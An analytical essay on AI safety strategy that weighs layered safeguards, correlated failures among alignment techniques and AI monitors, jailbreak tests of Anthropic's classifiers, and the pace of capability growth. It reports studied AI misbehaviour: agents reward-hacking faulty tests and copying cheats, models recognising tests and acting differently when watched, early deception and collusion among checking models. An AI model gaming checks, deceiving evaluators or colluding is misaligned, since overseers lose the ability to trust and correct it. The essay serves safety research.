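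AI changes a good deal in three months. The evaluator METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If people take T months to understand and fix a failure, and horizons double every D months, then by the time the fix is ready horizons have grown by a factor of

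2^(T/D)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow to about 1.8 times their length during a three-month delay, ten times during a one-year delay, and about a hundred times during a two-year delay. Aviation had decades to become safe, and the basic job of an airliner changed little in that time.

The formula does not measure danger, since a model that can work ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as harmful. A good fix may also carry over to later models, and AI may speed up the repairs, as Christiano expects. But Hendrycks's approach relies on correcting safeguards as problems appear, and at this pace developers may be correcting them for models they have already replaced. The incidents are good evidence that there will be warning signs, but weaker evidence that companies can respond to them quickly enough.

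### Whether risk management needs a speed limit

Hendrycks has himself become concerned about the speed of AI progress. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people could lose control of the process. They expect rival states to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks.

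In November 2026, the same month that Hendrycks called for a pause, CAIS organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

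These warnings partly support the case for a central problem. If continual risk management worked however fast AI advanced, there would be no need to stop AI from improving itself, because developers could just keep adding and repairing safeguards. Hendrycks's advice to scale up in small steps also implies that speed matters, since a small step is useful only if someone has time to examine the result before taking the next one. A limit on speed is therefore more than an extra layer of protection, because testing, monitoring and regulation all depend on it.

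Hendrycks has not conceded MIRI's main point, though. Someone can support slowing AI development without believing that one particular problem decides whether anyone survives. Yudkowsky recommended a kind of speed limit in 2017, under which a system would measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the changes. He wanted safety not to depend on guessing how fast an AI might improve.

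Others have proposed weaker limits than MIRI's halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that one leading company could stop its own capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals did not follow.

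A slowdown gives people more time to learn from each failure, which Hendrycks's approach needs. It helps much less if the decisive failure comes without warning, or if companies spend the extra time on products. The two sides would probably also disagree about when to lift a pause. MIRI would wait until people knew how to make a superhuman AI's goals safe. On the layered view, governments could let development continue in small steps once the combined safeguards had made the risk low enough, even if nobody could say alignment was solved.

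## Whether the safeguards would fail together

Hendrycks's arithmetic for layers assumes that they fail independently. Leading AI developers have also adopted defense in depth, so whether this assumption holds matters beyond his own work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth among the company's core principles and cites aerospace and nuclear power as models. In July 2026, after incidents involving a new model, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safety system around defense in depth. Google DeepMind appealed to the idea in a 2025 safety paper when discussing misuse by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that layers make AI systems more robust. For example, a developer might combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs.

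How much protection the layers give depends on how often they would all fail at once.

### How a shared weakness changes the arithmetic

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai calculate how often ten safeguards would all fail together if each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 10 billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one safeguard fails exactly when the others do, it happens 10% of the time, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

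Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there are four, each fails 10% of the time, and 2% of the time a shared condition defeats all four. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is each safeguard's overall failure rate and c is how often the shared condition occurs, then each safeguard's failure rate at other times is

q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

and the chance that all n safeguards fail together is

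c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here q is about 8.2%, and the chance of joint failure is just over 2%. If the four safeguards were independent, that chance would be 0.01%, or about 200 times lower.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% shared condition | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% | 10% |
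| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% | 10% |

With the shared condition, more safeguards of the same kind barely help after the third, and total reliability can never reach two nines (99%). Making the shared condition half as common would cut the risk to about 1%, a much larger reduction than six extra safeguards would achieve. Adding one safeguard that the condition doesn't affect would cut the risk to about 0.6%, even if that safeguard failed 30% of the time. Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more dependable techniques that share the weaknesses of existing ones.

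A developer who tests each safeguard separately will measure a 10% failure rate in all three cases. To find out which case applies, the developer has to test the whole system, as OpenAI says it does. A shared condition that occurs 2% of the time should show up after about fifty realistic trials, but no number of trials will reveal a condition that hasn't arisen yet, such as an AI far more capable than any the developer has tested. The condition also occurs 2% of the time only by accident, and an adversary that searches for holes might be able to produce it at will.

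### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai judged seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes. By a failure mode they mean a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The seven are:

- Cost: the safe system is so expensive or so weak that companies build something else.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
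- Early deception: models start pretending to share people's goals early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard-to-judge work: checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

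| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge work, dangerous generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers | The same five, plus collusion |
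| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard-to-judge work, dangerous generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
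| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, dangerous generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy for companies to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models. They share five failure modes, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than it would from three techniques that failed independently. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, which is close to what Soares fears from a sharp left turn.

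Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they clearly share. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate. Debate may also be hard to add to current training. Like iterated amplification, it assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas companies now develop most of the abilities first.

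These results are the judgments of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. For instance, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. And since they recorded only whether each technique was vulnerable, nobody can use the table to work out how often the techniques would fail together.

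Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, so they examined only part of Hendrycks's portfolio. It may well be the part whose failures overlap most, because all seven techniques try to make the AI itself safe. A filter outside the model, or a government inspector, would probably fail for other reasons. Dung and Mai consider such measures promising because they are so different from the seven techniques.

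However, outside measures can also share weaknesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass the developer's safety tests, attacks by hired testers and an outside audit, because all three depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere.

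### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Many proposed safeguards use one AI to check another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

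Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but buying the monitor from a different company may not solve the problem. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they had different makers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

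similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so a score of zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance.

Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against a key, the Llama model got 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

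This is good evidence that AI judges are not independent, but it doesn't show how often an AI monitor would miss a dangerous act. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than chance. Spotting sabotage is also a different task from answering exam questions. And the 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, but to estimate the risk of joint failure, a developer needs to know how often the monitor fails when the model it is watching has failed.

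### When a second layer helped

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes AI filters that block harmful requests and answers. The company tested them with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training, slightly better than Hendrycks's 90% rule of thumb.

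Those attacks came from a fixed list, but people can adapt. Anthropic next invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded for the first five days. Then four participants got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants got feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Still, determined people got past both layers within a week, even though those layers had stopped nearly every attack on the list.

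Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then studied which layers work well together in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared two filters, each a separate language model, and a probe, a simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity while it writes. The two filters tended to make the same errors, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe's errors were more independent, and combining it with the better filter reduced successful attacks well below what either managed alone. The probe and the filters had learned from the same kind of training data, so the benefit apparently came from the probe's use of the model's internal activity, as the arithmetic of common causes would predict.

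The new combination also adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original filters, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and, as of January 2026, no universal jailbreak. Experts had found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

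These results are the best support for the layered view in this debate, because they show real layers adding protection with overhead that companies will accept. But Anthropic was testing its own product against people who wanted forbidden information. The results provide little evidence about a model that is itself trying to deceive its developers. The probe would then be reading the deceiving model's own internal activity, and Dung and Mai list early deception as a weakness of representation engineering, which also works on a model's internal activity.

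### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also cause each other to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the test and to report a task they could not complete.

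Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 times. If the chance were 94%, all four would cheat about 78% of the time. Tests on single agents would therefore greatly understate the risk of a whole team cheating.

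The instructions could be a common cause of failure. One sentence told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who read it and had no cheat to copy, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who did not read it.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which let through only 1 of 172 cheats. By the usual measure, that made it an excellent safeguard, with more than two nines of reliability (over 99%). But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it, about a third, cheated anyway.

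Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single unlabeled cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before accepting any work, and that warnings reach the team before then.

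Starting afresh also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of the others within a few rounds, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

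The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Including it in a team might therefore help stop cheating from spreading, although Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all used programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. They show that failures can spread quickly between agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

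### Competition as a common cause

Among Hendrycks's systemic factors, competition is likely to weaken several safeguards at once, because the same managers decide how much to spend on testing, monitoring and security, and when to release a model. If commercial pressure doubled the failure rate of each of four otherwise independent safeguards from 10% to 20%, the chance of all four failing would rise sixteenfold, from 0.01% to 0.16%.

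According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some included a promise to stop. Under its framework, for example, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards were good enough. Such a promise is a backup for when other safeguards fall short, but it is unusually vulnerable to competition.

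In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that the organisers of CAIS's public statement later criticised. The change left the company's filters and monitors as they were but removed a backup for all of them. The timing alone doesn't prove that competition was the reason, but the main drawback of a unilateral pause is that others may carry on.

Competition doesn't always keep a leading AI company from pausing when it is worried enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI stopped a large training run in the summer of 2026 and kept many other jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down", according to a report quoted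 by Zvi Mowshowitz. But OpenAI acted after incidents had already happened, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide to resume.

An outside auditor would be less exposed to the same pressure to overlook problems, because it doesn't lose customers when a model comes out late. It would be less independent if it relied on the company for income or information, and it could find that a company had followed its own rules without knowing whether they were strict enough. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, there were no standardised external audits of whether companies followed their safety frameworks. In July, Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

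The audits don't begin until 2028. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the tasks that AI can complete will be about twelve times longer by then.
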